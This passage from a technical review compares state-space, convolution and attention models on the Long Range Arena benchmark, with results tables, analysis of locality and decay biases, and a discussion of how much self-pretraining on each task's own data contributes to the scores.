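| Text | 86.82 | 84.8 | 86.18 | 89.31 | 89.20 | 89.4 |
| Retrieval | 90.90 | 87.8 | 89.46 | 91.40 | 91.11 | 89.9 |
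| Image | 88.65 | 85.7 | 88.19 | 88.00 | 87.97 | 89.0 (colour) |
| Pathfinder | 94.20 | 84.6 | 93.06 | 95.33 | 95.46 | 95.1 |
| Path-X | 96.35 | 87.8 | 91.95 | 98.58 | 97.83 | 94.2 |
| Average | 86.09 | 81.88 | 84.89 | 87.46 | 87.17 | 86.3 |

The standard deviation across random seeds is at most 0.26 points for S5 on every task, and for S4 on the five tasks where it is listed in the S5 paper. By that measure, a difference of one point looks meaningful. S4D varies more, with a standard deviation of 1.24 points on Pathfinder.

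However, scores for the same model vary much more between teams than between seeds. Orvieto and colleagues retrained S5 and S4D in their own software and tuned both. S5 fell from 62.15% to 58.5% on ListOps and from 89.31% to 86.2% on Text. On Path-X, S4D rose from 91.95% to 97.5% while S5 fell from 98.58% to 96.0%, which reversed their order. A difference of one or two points between these models is therefore weak evidence that one architecture is better, even when it is much larger than the variation between seeds.

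### Decay on a long-range benchmark

DSS, S4D, S5, the LRU and SGConv all solved Path-X. All five can carry information over thousands of tokens without the signal growing out of control, have few parameters for the length of their kernels, and generally start with kernel weights that fade with distance. The HiPPO derivation is one way to get these properties, but the LRU and SGConv get them without it.

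Fading weights help on this benchmark, which is surprising because it was designed to test long-range dependence. If a task depends on distant tokens as much as on nearby ones, favoring nearby tokens should hurt performance.

Part of the answer may be that SGConv's weights fade slowly. With α = ½, each piece after the second is twice as long as the one before but has weights half as large, so its total weight is the same. If the learned numbers are similar in size, the nearest 64 positions in a Path-X kernel get about 20% of the total weight and the farthest 8,192 get about 10%. Distant tokens can therefore still affect the output together, even though each has very little weight.

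Alternatively, most of the tasks may depend less on distant information than their lengths suggest. Orvieto and colleagues searched for the best range of starting magnitudes for each task. The last column shows how many tokens it takes for an input's weight to fall to 37% at the upper end of that range.

| Task | Input length | Starting magnitudes | Longest starting memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | up to about 4,000 | 0.5 to 0.9 | about 9 tokens |
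| Retrieval | 4,000 per document | 0.5 to 0.9 | about 9 tokens |
| ListOps | up to about 2,000 | 0 to 0.99 | about 100 tokens |
| Colour images | 1,024 | 0.9 to 0.999 | about 1,000 tokens |
| Pathfinder | 1,024 | 0.9 to 0.999 | about 1,000 tokens |
| Path-X | 16,384 | 0.999 to 0.9999 | about 10,000 tokens |

On Text, the LRU started training with a memory of nine tokens, which is nine bytes, or a word or two. It reached 89.4%, higher than the revised S4. Text and Retrieval did not require a long memory at the start of training, although, as with the short kernels of S4-FouT, this does not prove that the trained model used only nearby bytes. On Path-X, by contrast, the best magnitudes gave every part of the state a starting memory of at least 1,000 tokens.

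## Attention with added local and smooth biases, 2022 to 2026

The state-space and convolution models that solved the LRA mostly start with kernel weights that fade gradually with distance, whereas a Transformer starts with almost no preference about which positions matter. If this explains the Transformer's low scores, adding a preference for nearby positions to attention should raise them. Scores for plain attention have hardly improved. *FLARE++* (2026), which proposes a more efficient form of attention, lists a five-task average of 57.51% for full attention, compared with 54.39% in 2020 and 59.24% in *Luna*.

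### Mega's moving average

Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Mega*, put a moving average in front of attention. An ordinary exponential moving average mixes each input into a running total, $y_t = \alpha x_t + (1-\alpha)\,y_{t-1}$, with α between 0 and 1. A large α gives a new input a lot of weight, but also makes the average forget it quickly. Mega separates the two effects with a damping factor δ, also between 0 and 1:

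$$y_t = \alpha x_t + (1-\alpha\delta)\,y_{t-1}.$$

With α = 0.5, the ordinary average halves an input's weight at every token, so almost nothing is left after 100 tokens. With δ = 0.01, the input keeps 99.5% of its weight at each token and 61% after 100.

Mega runs h of these averages on each channel and learns how to combine them. The combined kernel weight at distance j is

$$K_j = \sum_{n=1}^{h} \eta_n\,\alpha_n\beta_n\,(1-\alpha_n\delta_n)^j,$$

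where $\beta_n$ scales the input to each average and $\eta_n$ scales its output. This is the kernel of a diagonal SSM, and Ma and colleagues themselves call the moving average a simplified state-space model. Its eigenvalues are real numbers between 0 and 1, so each part of the kernel fades without oscillating. Its starting values do not come from HiPPO.

A Mega layer then works as follows:

1. The moving average turns the input X into X′.
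2. The layer computes queries and keys from X′, so they describe each token in its context. It computes the values from the original X.
3. A single attention head produces a weighted average of the values, with a relative-position term added to the match scores.
4. A gate computed from X′ scales the attention output. The layer adds the result to a transformed copy of X′ and applies a nonlinear function.
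5. A second gate mixes the outcome with the original input X.

The moving average therefore affects the output both through the attention weights and directly in step 4. If the first gate closes, the layer still works as a gated moving average without attention.

Mega averaged 88.21% on the LRA over five random seeds, two points above the revised S4, although Ma and colleagues kept it about as small as the first S4. When they removed the moving average, accuracy on Text and Image fell sharply, so gated attention with relative positions was not enough by itself. A single moving average per channel was enough for a large improvement.

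Softmax did not prevent Mega from scoring well on Text and Image. With softmax, Mega scored 90.43% on Text and 89.87% on Image. The Image score was more than twice the 2020 Transformer's. Replacing softmax with a function that does not force the weights to sum to one raised the Image score to 90.43% and slightly lowered the Text score.

Ma and colleagues also tested Mega-chunk, a version that takes less compute because tokens attend only within blocks of 128, or 4,096 on Path-X. It averaged 85.66%. On Text, even blocks of 16 bytes gave around 90%, so attention needed only a very short range once the moving average was in place. Miralles-González and colleagues retrained Mega in 2025 as part of their study of locality.

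### One S4 layer below local attention

*Efficient Long Sequence Modeling via State Space Augmented Transformer* (Zuo, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes SPADE, a model with a state-space component only in its bottom layer. This layer runs S4 and local attention side by side and combines their outputs with a learned matrix. The layers above use only local attention. SPADE has no separate positional encoding, because S4 already processes the tokens in order.

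| Task | S4, revised | Mega | Mega-chunk | SPADE, softmax windows | SPADE, Mega-chunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ListOps | 59.60 | 63.14 | 58.76 | 59.70 | 60.50 |
| Text | 86.82 | 90.43 | 90.19 | 87.55 | 90.69 |
| Retrieval | 90.90 | 91.25 | 90.97 | 90.13 | 91.17 |
| Image | 88.65 | 90.44 | 85.80 | 89.11 | 88.22 |
| Pathfinder | 94.20 | 96.01 | 94.41 | 96.42 | 96.23 |
| Path-X | 96.35 | 97.98 | 93.81 | 94.22 | 97.60 |
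| Average | 86.09 | 88.21 | 85.66 | 86.19 | 87.40 |

SPADE's best average, 87.40%, comes from a version that uses Mega-chunk for local attention, so it contains Mega's moving average as well as S4. With ordinary softmax windows, SPADE averaged 86.19%.

Zuo and colleagues compare this with 46.71% for a Transformer with local attention alone, but their single S4 layer probably accounts for much less than the difference of almost 40 points. The lower figure comes from Tay and colleagues' 2020 experiment, and Xiong and colleagues later got much better scores from local attention without any state-space component.

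In language modelling, S4 helped SPADE even when Zuo and colleagues froze it at its HiPPO starting values. The model reached a perplexity of 18.5 on Wikipedia text, compared with 19.7 for local attention alone. Moving S4 from the bottom layer to the top made the results much worse because, they explain, the local attention layers then had no information about position.

The LRA scores of Mega and SPADE don't show whether attention can do well without a state-space component. S4 alone averages 86.09%, almost the same as SPADE with softmax windows, so S4 could account for most of SPADE's score. Mega has a moving average in every layer, which can carry information along the sequence as well as bias the attention weights.

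### Local and smooth attention

In *Viewing Transformers Through the Lens of Long Convolutions Layers*, the ICML version of their 2023 preprint, Zimerman and Wolf (2024) added biases to attention without using a recurrence or new trainable parameters. They first argued that attention was already expressive enough, because a Transformer layer with N heads and long enough vectors can reproduce an SSM layer with N channels. Reproducing the S4 model used on Path-X would take 256 heads per layer, whereas their own models had eight.

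They also consider training difficulties an unlikely cause. Attention treats every pair of tokens in the same way, so the training signal should not vanish over long distances. This leaves poor generalisation as the likely cause, which a better inductive bias could correct. The argument about training is the weaker one, because it covers only general instability and problems that grow with distance. Attention could also fail to learn which tokens matter, regardless of how far apart they are.

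Their local and smooth (LaS) attention computes

$$\mathrm{Pool}\left(\mathrm{softmax}\left(e^{-\alpha D}\odot\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)\right)V,$$

where $D_{ij} = i-j$ is the distance from token i back to token j. Tokens attend only to themselves and earlier tokens. Each head has its own fixed α, and one head has α = 0, which leaves its scores unchanged. Pooling replaces each attention weight with the average of three or five neighbouring weights in its row.

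The factor $e^{-\alpha D}$, which Zimerman and Wolf describe as exponential decay, shrinks the match scores rather than the attention weights. Before normalisation, a score of 4 gives a weight of $e^4 \approx 55$ and a score of −4 gives 0.018. Where the factor is ½, these weights become 7.4 and 0.14. At large distances, both approach 1. A head's weights can therefore differ sharply among nearby tokens, while distant tokens all get similar weights whatever they contain. In an SSM with a fading kernel, by contrast, the distant weights themselves approach zero.

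The decay also seems to have been mild. Zimerman and Wolf describe the range of α ambiguously, but the most natural reading of their settings is a maximum of 0.0001 on Text and 0.001 on Image. At those values, the decay factor would still be 0.67 across a 4,000-byte review and 0.36 across an image.

Pooling is equivalent to a small convolution. For a window of three, and ignoring the ends of the sequence,

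$$\sum_j \frac{a_{i,j-1}+a_{ij}+a_{i,j+1}}{3}\,v_j = \sum_j a_{ij}\,\frac{v_{j-1}+v_j+v_{j+1}}{3}.$$

Smoothing the weights therefore gives the same result as averaging each value with its neighbours before applying ordinary attention. The small convolution that had helped Tay and colleagues' Transformer on the Image task was similar, but it was learned and was applied to the two-dimensional picture.

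| Model | ListOps | Text | Retrieval | Image | Pathfinder | Five-task average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, *Luna* | 37.11 | 65.21 | 79.14 | 42.94 | 71.83 | 59.24 |
| LaS attention | 53.05 | 79.28 | 85.56 | 70.44 | 81.62 | 73.99 |
| LaS attention in blocks of 128 | 46.21 | 79.11 | 83.84 | 64.90 | 54.61 | 65.73 |
| S4, first published | 58.35 | 76.02 | 87.09 | 87.26 | 86.05 | 78.95 |
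| S4, revised | 59.60 | 86.82 | 90.90 | 88.65 | 94.20 | 84.03 |

LaS attention scored 14.75 points above the *Luna* team's Transformer. That gain is about three quarters of the gap between that Transformer and the first S4, and three fifths of the gap between it and the revised S4. Zimerman and Wolf give no score for Path-X, the task on which Transformers and SSMs differ most clearly.

Zimerman and Wolf suggest that LaS attention may trail the best models because it reads in only one direction. This could explain part of the ten-point gap to the revised S4, but the first S4 also read in one direction and was five points ahead. Most of that five-point difference comes from Image, where S4 led by 17 points, while LaS attention did better on Text. The Image comparison was also unequal because, to save computation, Zimerman and Wolf used half the width of S4 and trained for 100 passes over the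 data instead of 200.

### Which bias helped

To separate the two biases, Zimerman and Wolf ran further tests on four tasks, with attention limited to blocks of 128 tokens. They also tried ALiBi, an existing method that lowers each match score in proportion to the distance between tokens. This multiplies each unnormalised weight by a factor that shrinks exponentially with distance, much as in an SSM's kernel.

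| Added to attention | ListOps | Text | Retrieval | Image | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALiBi | 39.94 | 66.10 | 77.61 | 42.24 | 56.47 |
| Score decay | 41.08 | 70.65 | 81.42 | 59.48 | 63.16 |
| Smoothing | 46.13 | 75.86 | 80.64 | 61.38 | 66.00 |
| Smoothing and ALiBi | 40.61 | 66.35 | 81.02 | 51.68 | 59.92 |
| Smoothing and score decay | 46.21 | 79.11 | 83.84 | 64.90 | 68.52 |

Smoothing alone did better than score decay alone, and adding score decay to smoothing gained another 2.5 points. Adding ALiBi to smoothing instead lowered the average by six points. This fits poorly with the idea that attention mainly lacks exponentially fading weights, although Li and colleagues found decay crucial for SGConv's kernels on Text. But ALiBi was designed to help language models read texts longer than those they trained on, so its decay rates may not suit the LRA.

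The comparison does not include attention without either bias, so it does not show the biases' combined effect. The Transformer in *Luna* averages 56.1% on these four tasks, but it was trained differently and could attend to the whole input.

Limiting attention to blocks of 128 tokens hardly changed LaS attention's accuracy on Text but lowered it on Pathfinder from 81.62% to 54.61%, which is close to chance. Each block covers only four rows of a Pathfinder image. Mega-chunk used blocks of the same size and scored 94.41%, because its moving average carries information from one block to the next. Mega's advantage on this task therefore comes from more than a bias in its attention weights.

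The added biases reduce performance on tasks that do not suit them. In a synthetic test of picking out one element from a sequence, LaS attention explained 78% of the variation in the correct outputs, compared with 97% for ordinary attention. In language modelling, LaS attention was slightly better on two small character-level datasets but worse on WikiText-103, a larger word-level one, where its perplexity was 21.87 compared with 20.20 for ordinary attention. Most of that loss came from smoothing, since score decay alone gave 20.34. Amos and colleagues instead gave rotary Transformers a suitable bias by pretraining them on each task's own data, without changing the attention formula.

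### Decay without softmax

Decay has a larger effect in linear attention, which replaces the exponential in softmax with a simpler function of the queries and keys. *Linear Attention for Efficient Bidirectional Sequence Modeling* (Afzal, Abad Rocamora and colleagues, 2025) reports that linear attention without decay failed Path-X and averaged 50.41% on the other five tasks. Versions that multiply the weight between positions i and j by $\lambda^{|i-j|}$, or by a similar factor that depends on the input, could solve the LRA when training started from suitable values.

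This does not show that softmax attention could do the same. Without the exponential, attention to earlier tokens becomes a recurrence,

$$S_i = \lambda S_{i-1} + k_i v_i^{\top},$$

in which a matrix S stores what the model has read so far. With decay, linear attention is thus itself close to a state-space model.

### A phase-coherent Transformer on Path-X

Hioki (2026), in *Complex-valued Phase-Coherent Transformers*, reports 92.71% on Path-X for a model that combines attention with a recurrence, both using complex numbers. A complex number has a magnitude and an angle, called its phase. Hioki's attention scales every query and key to length one, then computes the score

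$$s_{ij} = \sqrt{d}\;\mathrm{Re}\langle \bar q_i, \bar k_j\rangle,$$

where the bars mark the rescaled vectors and Re takes the real part. The score depends on how well the two vectors' directions match, including their phases, but not on their lengths.

For Path-X, Hioki replaced softmax with a threshold called screening:

$$a_{ij} = r^2\max(s_{ij}-t,\,0)^2,$$

where training sets r and t. Tokens that score below t get no weight, and the weights need not sum to one. The model has six recurrence layers and only two attention layers, which work within blocks of 1,024 pixels, or eight rows of the image. The recurrence is the LRU's, running in both directions, so it has to carry all information over longer distances.

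This model differs greatly from a softmax Transformer. The experiments do not establish that attention helped, because Hioki did not test the model without its attention layers, and the LRU scored 94.2% with no attention. Fixing the recurrence's angles at zero, which removes its oscillation, kept accuracy at chance. When the starting angles lay between 0 and π/50, the model reached 99.9% on the training images but only 53% on the test images. Widening the range to π/10 restored test accuracy to 92%.

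Mega's moving average does not oscillate either, yet Mega scored 97.98% on Path-X. Its attention, which includes relative positions, may supply the positional information that Hioki's recurrence gets from phase. If so, Mega is better evidence than Hioki's model that attention can help solve Path-X.

Hioki calls the setting "rule-compliant" because the model gets only the one-dimensional pixel sequence and one label per image, with no two-dimensional structure, extra supervision or handcrafted features. This definition leaves out the LRA repository's limits on model size. Hioki also says the model had no task-specific tuning, but its starting magnitudes and angles are the ones Orvieto and colleagues chose for Path-X.

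Hioki's attention scored far lower on the LRA without the recurrence. A version with a smooth gate instead of the threshold reached 66.5% on Text and 37.2% on Image, compared with 62.7% and 22.2% for real-valued softmax attention with a similar number of parameters. The Image models trained for only about 11 passes over the data, compared with 200 in 2020, so their scores are probably lower than either model could reach with longer training. Hioki withdrew an earlier score of 100% on Text, which came from checking four training examples at a time and stopping when all four were correct.

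In the earlier version, *Complex-Valued Phase-Coherent Transformer* (2026), Hioki had blamed softmax for making tokens compete for attention. The later experiments ruled this out. On four small diagnostic tasks, complex attention with softmax did as well as the smooth gate once the queries and keys were rescaled to length one. Without this rescaling, the scores within each row were almost identical at the start of training, so attention was uniform. It got almost no signal about which tokens to prefer and was still uniform after 30,000 steps.

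Complex attention without rescaling could in principle represent the same solutions, so this was a failure of training, a kind of failure that Zimerman and Wolf's argument does not rule out. Rescaling also helped ordinary real-valued softmax attention, raising its score to 100% on a copying task and from 0% to 26% on a retrieval task, but Hioki did not test that version on the LRA.

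## Pretraining on the task's own data, 2023 to 2024

Amos and colleagues kept the attention formula but changed the training. Before giving a Transformer any labels, they trained it to fill in missing parts of the task's own inputs. A model of the 2020 size then averaged 81.81% on the six LRA tasks, up from 53.66%. A larger one averaged 86.21%, about the same as the revised S4's 86.09%. The paper won one of five Outstanding Paper awards at ICLR 2024. In *ICLR 2024 Outstanding Paper Awards*, Choi, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) called it surprising that training from scratch underestimates Transformers.

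### Predicting the inputs first

Self-pretraining (SPT) works as follows:

1. Take the training inputs of a single LRA task and set the labels aside.
2. Hide some tokens in each sequence and train the model to predict them from the rest. Amos and colleagues hid 50% of the tokens in the three picture tasks, 15% in Text and Retrieval, and 10% in ListOps. A model that reads in only one direction predicts each next token instead.
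3. Keep the weights that predicted best on validation data, and replace the output layer with one that scores the task's labels.
4. Fine-tune the whole model on the labels.

Hiding half the pixels in a Path-X image gives the model 8,192 predictions to learn from on every pass. Because the model sees no data from outside the task, Amos and colleagues describe SPT as a way of choosing the starting weights. They credit the idea to earlier work on images and text, in which pretraining on a task's own data often did about as well as pretraining on far larger datasets.

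### The 2020 Transformer with new starting weights

In their first comparison, Amos and colleagues used the model sizes of Tay and colleagues and copied the 2020 scores as the baseline. Coser, Zollo and colleagues repeated the experiment on five tasks in *Towards Understanding Self-Pretraining for Sequence Classification* (2026), and also retrained the Transformer from scratch in the same code. They left out Path-X because of the compute it required.

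| Task | From scratch, 2020 | Masked SPT | Next-token SPT | From scratch, Coser and colleagues | Masked SPT, Coser and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ListOps | 36.37 | 59.75 | 59.15 | 40.2 | 56 |
| Text | 64.27 | 89.27 | 88.81 | 65.3 | 89 |
| Retrieval | 57.46 | 88.64 | 90.38 | 77.6 | 88 |
| Image | 42.44 | 74.22 | 76.00 | 49.9 | 72 |
| Pathfinder | 71.40 | 88.45 | 88.49 | 67 | 85 |
| Path-X | fail | 87.73 | 88.05 | – | – |
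| Five-task average | 54.39 | 80.07 | 80.57 | 60.0 | 78.0 |
| Six-task average | 53.66 | 81.34 | 81.81 | – | – |

With next-token SPT, this small Transformer passes S4 as first published, which averaged 80.48%. On Path-X the two are 0.05 points apart.

The 28-point gain partly reflects a weak baseline. *FlashAttention* (2022), which introduced the attention software that Amos and colleagues used, had already reported a five-task average of 59.3% for a retrained Transformer, including 81.6% on Retrieval. In the runs by Coser and colleagues, SPT added 18 points on the five tasks, rather than the 26 implied by the 2020 baseline. More than half of the gap between those two figures comes from Retrieval, where the 2020 Transformer had trained for only about one pass through the data.

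Amos and colleagues also changed how the model combined its final vectors, using their average, their maximum or the last vector instead of the classification token used in 2020. They report that this choice mattered most on Path-X, but that without SPT, Transformers did not score above chance there with any of these methods.

SPT raised accuracy on ListOps by about 23 points. This is puzzling because the digits in an expression are random, and the model can rarely infer a hidden one from its context. The brackets are more predictable, and learning to predict them may teach the model which parts of an expression belong together.

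### Larger models with rotary embeddings

For the second comparison, Amos and colleagues switched to rotary embeddings and retuned the Transformers. They enlarged the models for four tasks. The Image model, for example, went from three layers of width 64 to six of width 256. The ListOps and Text models kept their six layers of width 512.

| Task | Transformer, from scratch | Transformer, SPT | S4, from scratch | S4, SPT |
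|---|---|---|---|---|
| ListOps | 47.90 | 61.49 | 59.60 | 61.25 |
| Text | 79.08 | 91.02 | 86.82 | 90.34 |
| Retrieval | 82.31 | 91.57 | 90.90 | 88.74 |
| Image | 75.04 | 86.04 | 88.65 | 89.36 |
| Pathfinder | 76.64 | 94.16 | 94.20 | 94.92 |
| Path-X | 84.72 | 92.98 | 96.35 | 96.94 |
| Average | 74.28 | 86.21 | 86.09 | 86.75 |

(The last average is the published one. The task scores above it average 86.93%.)

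When both models use SPT, the Transformer leads by less than one point on ListOps and Text and by 2.8 points on Retrieval. The Retrieval gap is mainly because SPT lowered S4's score on that task. S4 leads on all three picture tasks, including by 3.3 points on Image and 4.0 on Path-X.

The softmax Transformer's 84.72% on Path-X without pretraining would be remarkable by itself, but it is hard to reconcile with the paper's appendix. There, Amos and colleagues write that Transformers trained from scratch on Path-X did not exceed 52% even on the training images after eight passes. They may mean the smaller models without rotary embeddings, but they do not say so.

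### Dividing up the gain

Between the 2020 Transformer and the best one in the second comparison lie 32.55 points. How much of this SPT contributed depends on the order in which one makes the changes:

| Order of changes | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| Size, rotary embedding and tuning, then SPT | 53.66 → 74.28 (+20.62) | 74.28 → 86.21 (+11.93) |
| SPT, then size, rotary embedding and tuning | 53.66 → 81.81 (+28.15) | 81.81 → 86.21 (+4.40) |

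If the gains from pretraining alone and from a better positional encoding alone were independent, they would add up to 48.77 points and the Transformer would score an impossible 102%. The gains overlap because both changes give the model a better way of relating positions, so each helps less when the other is already in place.

The overlap also appears on the Image task when model size is held fixed. SPT raised the score of the 2020 Image model, which has about 100,000 weights in its layers, from 42.44% to 74.22%, a gain of 32 points. Amos and colleagues also trained a rotary Transformer of about 100,000 parameters, which scored 68.51% from scratch and 74.43% with SPT, a gain of 6 points. The rotary model gained less because it started from a higher score, and the two models scored almost the same with SPT.

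Size cannot explain the improvement from scratch on ListOps and Text, where the models stayed the same size but scored 11.5 and 14.8 points more than in 2020. Rotary embedding is a possible cause, but when Coser and colleagues added only that to the small models, accuracy without SPT fell from 50.1% to 48.7% on Image and rose from 67.1% to 67.9% on Pathfinder. These were single runs on two tasks, but they suggest that tuning accounts for a good part of the 20.6 points. Amos and colleagues did not vary the encoding and the training settings separately.

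This division of the gain also depends on the doubtful Path-X score. If the rotary Transformer trained from scratch had failed that task, its average would be 68.5%. Size, rotary embedding and tuning would then account for 14.8 points of the gain, and SPT for 17.7.

In the published figures, the revised S4 led the 2020 Transformer by 32 points. About 21 points of that gap disappear without any pretraining, and SPT closes the remaining 12.

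### Learning attention weights from labels

Coser and colleagues investigated why SPT helps so much. They first trained Transformers from scratch with the attention weights frozen at their random starting values. Accuracy stayed at 40% on ListOps, 78% on Retrieval and 65% on Text, and rose from 50.3% to 53.5% on Image. Only Pathfinder got worse, falling from 67.2% to chance. Training the attention weights therefore gave no benefit on four of the five tasks, so the scores of Transformers trained from scratch on those tasks are weak evidence of what softmax attention can do with a long sequence.

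Next, Coser and colleagues pretrained one-layer models, kept some of the weights and reset the others to random values before fine-tuning.

| Weights kept from SPT | Image | Pathfinder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.6 | 67.2 |
| All | 60.3 | 70.5 |
| Only those for queries and keys | 60.7 | 70.4 |
| All except those for queries and keys | 50.2 | 67.9 |

In these small models, the query and key weights accounted for almost all of the benefit. After SPT but before fine-tuning, they made each token attend mostly to its neighbours, whereas randomly initialised weights give nearly uniform attention. During SPT, the weights had learned to use the sinusoidal encodings to favour short distances, much like the preference that Zimerman and Wolf built in by hand. In deeper models, keeping only the pretrained attention weights recovered a small part of the gain, probably because they no longer matched the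 layers around them.

A calculation shows why labels may fail to produce this preference. Suppose a classifier averages the outputs of one attention layer. With the attention weights $a_{ij}$ and values $v_j$, that average is

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_i o_i = \frac{1}{L}\sum_j \Big(\sum_i a_{ij}\Big)\, v_j,$$

so it depends only on the total attention that each token receives. If every token attends equally to all the others and itself, each token receives a total of 1. If every token attends only to itself, each again receives 1, and the classifier gets exactly the same input. The label therefore provides no gradient for moving from the first pattern towards the second. Predicting hidden tokens does, because it compares the output at each position with the token that belongs there.

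Coser and colleagues prove a version of this for attention that departs only slightly from uniform and whose scores do not depend on the content. Real Transformers have nonlinear functions between the attention and the averaging, so the labels do provide some signal. The proof identifies one obstacle but does not measure its size on the LRA.

The two teams disagree about what SPT improves. Amos and colleagues say that most of their models reached almost perfect training accuracy from scratch, so the gain must come from better generalisation. Coser and colleagues emphasise optimisation, because SPT raised the training accuracy of a one-layer Image model from 69% to 93%. In their three-layer model, training accuracy rose by 8 points, from 88% to 96%, while validation accuracy rose by 22 points. Better fitting alone is unlikely to explain the larger validation gain, so SPT seems to improve both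 optimisation and generalisation.

### The cost of a second phase

SPT tripled the training time in Coser and colleagues' experiments, which used 200 passes over the data for pretraining and 100 for fine-tuning, compared with 100 passes from scratch. This raises the possibility that the Transformer only needed to train longer.

Amos and colleagues tested this on two tasks. They fixed the total number of passes at 150 for Image and 30 for Text, and varied the share used for SPT.

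| Share of passes spent on SPT | Transformer, Image | Transformer, Text | S4, Image | S4, Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.04 | 79.08 | 87.83 | 87.51 |
| 20% | 84.45 | 90.20 | 87.15 | 89.50 |
| 40% | 84.95 | 90.56 | 87.72 | 89.10 |
| 60% | 84.32 | 90.65 | 87.63 | 88.87 |

The Transformer gained 11 points on Text when six passes of label training were replaced with self-pretraining (SPT). S4 gained two points on Text and nothing on Image. For Path-X, Amos and colleagues report only training accuracy, which was at most 52% after two days of training on labels and at least 78% after one day of SPT and one day of fine-tuning.

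How much pretraining a model needs varies by task. In the runs by Coser and colleagues, ten passes of SPT gave almost the full benefit on Image and ListOps, but Pathfinder accuracy was only 73% after 100 passes and reached 85% after 200. Miralles-González and colleagues later dropped the separate pretraining phase and trained models to predict hidden tokens and labels together.

### Less data, and other data

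If SPT replaces a missing inductive bias, it should help most when labelled examples are scarce. Amos and colleagues trained S4 on subsets of the Image and Text training sets, ranging from 0.5% (about 225 images or 125 reviews) to 100%, with the number of pretraining steps fixed. SPT helped only modestly with the full data, but gave a relative improvement of up to 30% on small subsets. So S4's own bias is not enough when data are very scarce. Amos and colleagues did not run this test with Transformers.

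They also tried Pythia 70M, a small Transformer language model pretrained on a large text collection called the Pile rather than on the task's own data. Its usual tokens are fragments of words, so it had to adapt to single characters and pixels during fine-tuning. It could not run Path-X.

| | ListOps | Text | Retrieval | Image | Pathfinder | Five-task average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M, random start | 41.20 | 69.29 | 76.45 | 52.55 | 74.31 | 62.76 |
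| Pythia 70M, pretrained on text | 43.05 | 83.41 | 84.29 | 67.41 | 80.05 | 71.64 |
| Rotary Transformer, from scratch | 47.90 | 79.08 | 82.31 | 75.04 | 76.64 | 72.19 |

Text pretraining raised the average on the five tasks other than Path-X by 8.9 points. The gain looks smaller in the published averages, 62.76% and 68.04%, because the first leaves out Path-X and the second counts it as 50%. Amos and colleagues say that Pythia generally lags behind their Transformer from scratch, but the two models' averages on these five tasks are about half a point apart, and Pythia is ahead on three.

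Pretraining on text raised accuracy by 14 to 15 points on both Image and Text, so some of the benefit does not depend on the kind of data. Most of the benefit, though, does seem to depend on it, at least for small models. When Coser and colleagues pretrained an Image model on Pathfinder drawings, validation accuracy rose from 50% to 57%, compared with 72% after pretraining on the photographs themselves. Pretraining on photographs added only one point on Pathfinder.

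### State-space models with random starting values

S4's design also supplies a bias, so SPT might make parts of it unnecessary. Amos and colleagues compared S4 with a diagonal linear recurrent network, a simpler relative of the LRU that adds each input, unscaled, to every entry of the state. They started each model either from the values its designers recommend for long-range tasks or from small random numbers. The averages below cover ListOps, Text, Image and Path-X.

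| Model and starting values | Path-X, from scratch | Path-X, SPT | Average, from scratch | Average, SPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4, HiPPO | 96.35 | 96.94 | 82.9 | 84.5 |
| S4, random | 73.57 | 91.05 | 74.3 | 82.6 |
| Diagonal, recommended | 92.33 | 96.38 | 77.3 | 83.5 |
| Diagonal, random | 50.04 | 94.59 | 55.0 | 80.6 |

The four averages spanned 28 points when the models were trained from scratch, but only 4 with SPT. With SPT, the random diagonal network rose from chance to 94.59% on Path-X, where Orvieto and colleagues had needed carefully chosen magnitudes, angles and input scales. Starting values therefore matter a great deal when a model learns from labels alone and much less once it has learned from the inputs, though a good start still added two to three points on average after SPT.

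Amos and colleagues also examined the kernels of S4 models after SPT and before fine-tuning. For each distance, they took the largest absolute weight across channels and compared it with that of the HiPPO kernels S4 normally starts with. HiPPO kernels fade at a fixed rate, but the learned kernels faded at rates that varied by task and layer. On Text, the learned kernels were more local than HiPPO's. On Path-X, they had peaks at multiples of 128 positions, which is the width of the image.

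A model learns the local kernels on Text by filling in hidden characters, which are usually best predicted from the neighbouring letters. The kernels therefore do not prove that judging a review needs only nearby letters. They did not hurt performance, though, since S4 scored 3.5 points higher on Text with SPT than without it.

### Objections to the comparison

The LRA's rules forbid pretraining, partly to separate its benefits from those of the architecture, so these scores are not comparable with the official ones. SPT partly preserves this separation, because every model learns from the same task data and Amos and colleagues also applied SPT to S4. The rule still makes sense for the narrower question of how well models learn from labels alone. In that setting, the revised S4 beats even the larger Transformer by 12 points, which is an advantage for anyone training a small model without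 pretraining.

A second difficulty is that the Transformer did not attend to the full input on Path-X. To save computation, Amos and colleagues split the 16,384 pixels into four blocks of 4,096, each covering 32 rows of the image, and let each block attend only to itself and its neighbours. This restriction is mild, since it keeps ten of the sixteen possible pairs of blocks. Information can also move one block per layer, so it can travel from the first row to the last in three layers, and the models had four or five. The result therefore shows that softmax attention can solve Path-X, but not that a single layer can connect any two pixels.

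Amos and colleagues found PathX-256 computationally infeasible for their Transformers, even with SPT, because its images of 256 by 256 pixels become sequences of 65,536 tokens. S4 scored 67.82% from scratch and 87.11% with SPT. They present the second score as a large improvement on the best earlier result, which they give as the 63.1% that *FlashAttention* reported for a Transformer with sparse attention. They repeated the comparison in a 2025 summary of their work. But *Simple Hardware-Efficient Long Convolutions for Sequence Modeling* (2023) had already reported 92.2% for plain convolutions with regularised kernels, after ten hours of training.

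*FlashFFTConv* (Fu, Kumbong and colleagues, 2023) took this line of work further in November 2023, reporting 96.1% on Path-512, which has 262,144 pixels per image. It used a faster way of computing long convolutions, without which the model ran out of memory. For sequences of this length, the compute and memory that attention requires are a stronger argument for convolutions and SSMs than the accuracy gap on the LRA. The scores are weaker evidence of how far apart a model can relate pixels, because the paths do not grow in proportion to the images. According to *FlashAttention*, the paths in PathX-256 are relatively shorter than those in Path-X, which makes a high score easier to get.

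A clear gap also remains on Speech Commands after SPT. In this task, which is outside the LRA, a model sorts raw recordings, each 16,000 samples long, into 35 classes.

| Task and reading direction | Transformer, from scratch | Transformer, SPT | S4, from scratch | S4, SPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, both directions | 86.93 | 91.49 | 96.08 | 96.52 |
| Speech, one direction | 84.55 | 86.13 | 93.60 | 95.09 |
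| Colour photographs | 79.41 | 90.29 | 91.13 | 91.67 |

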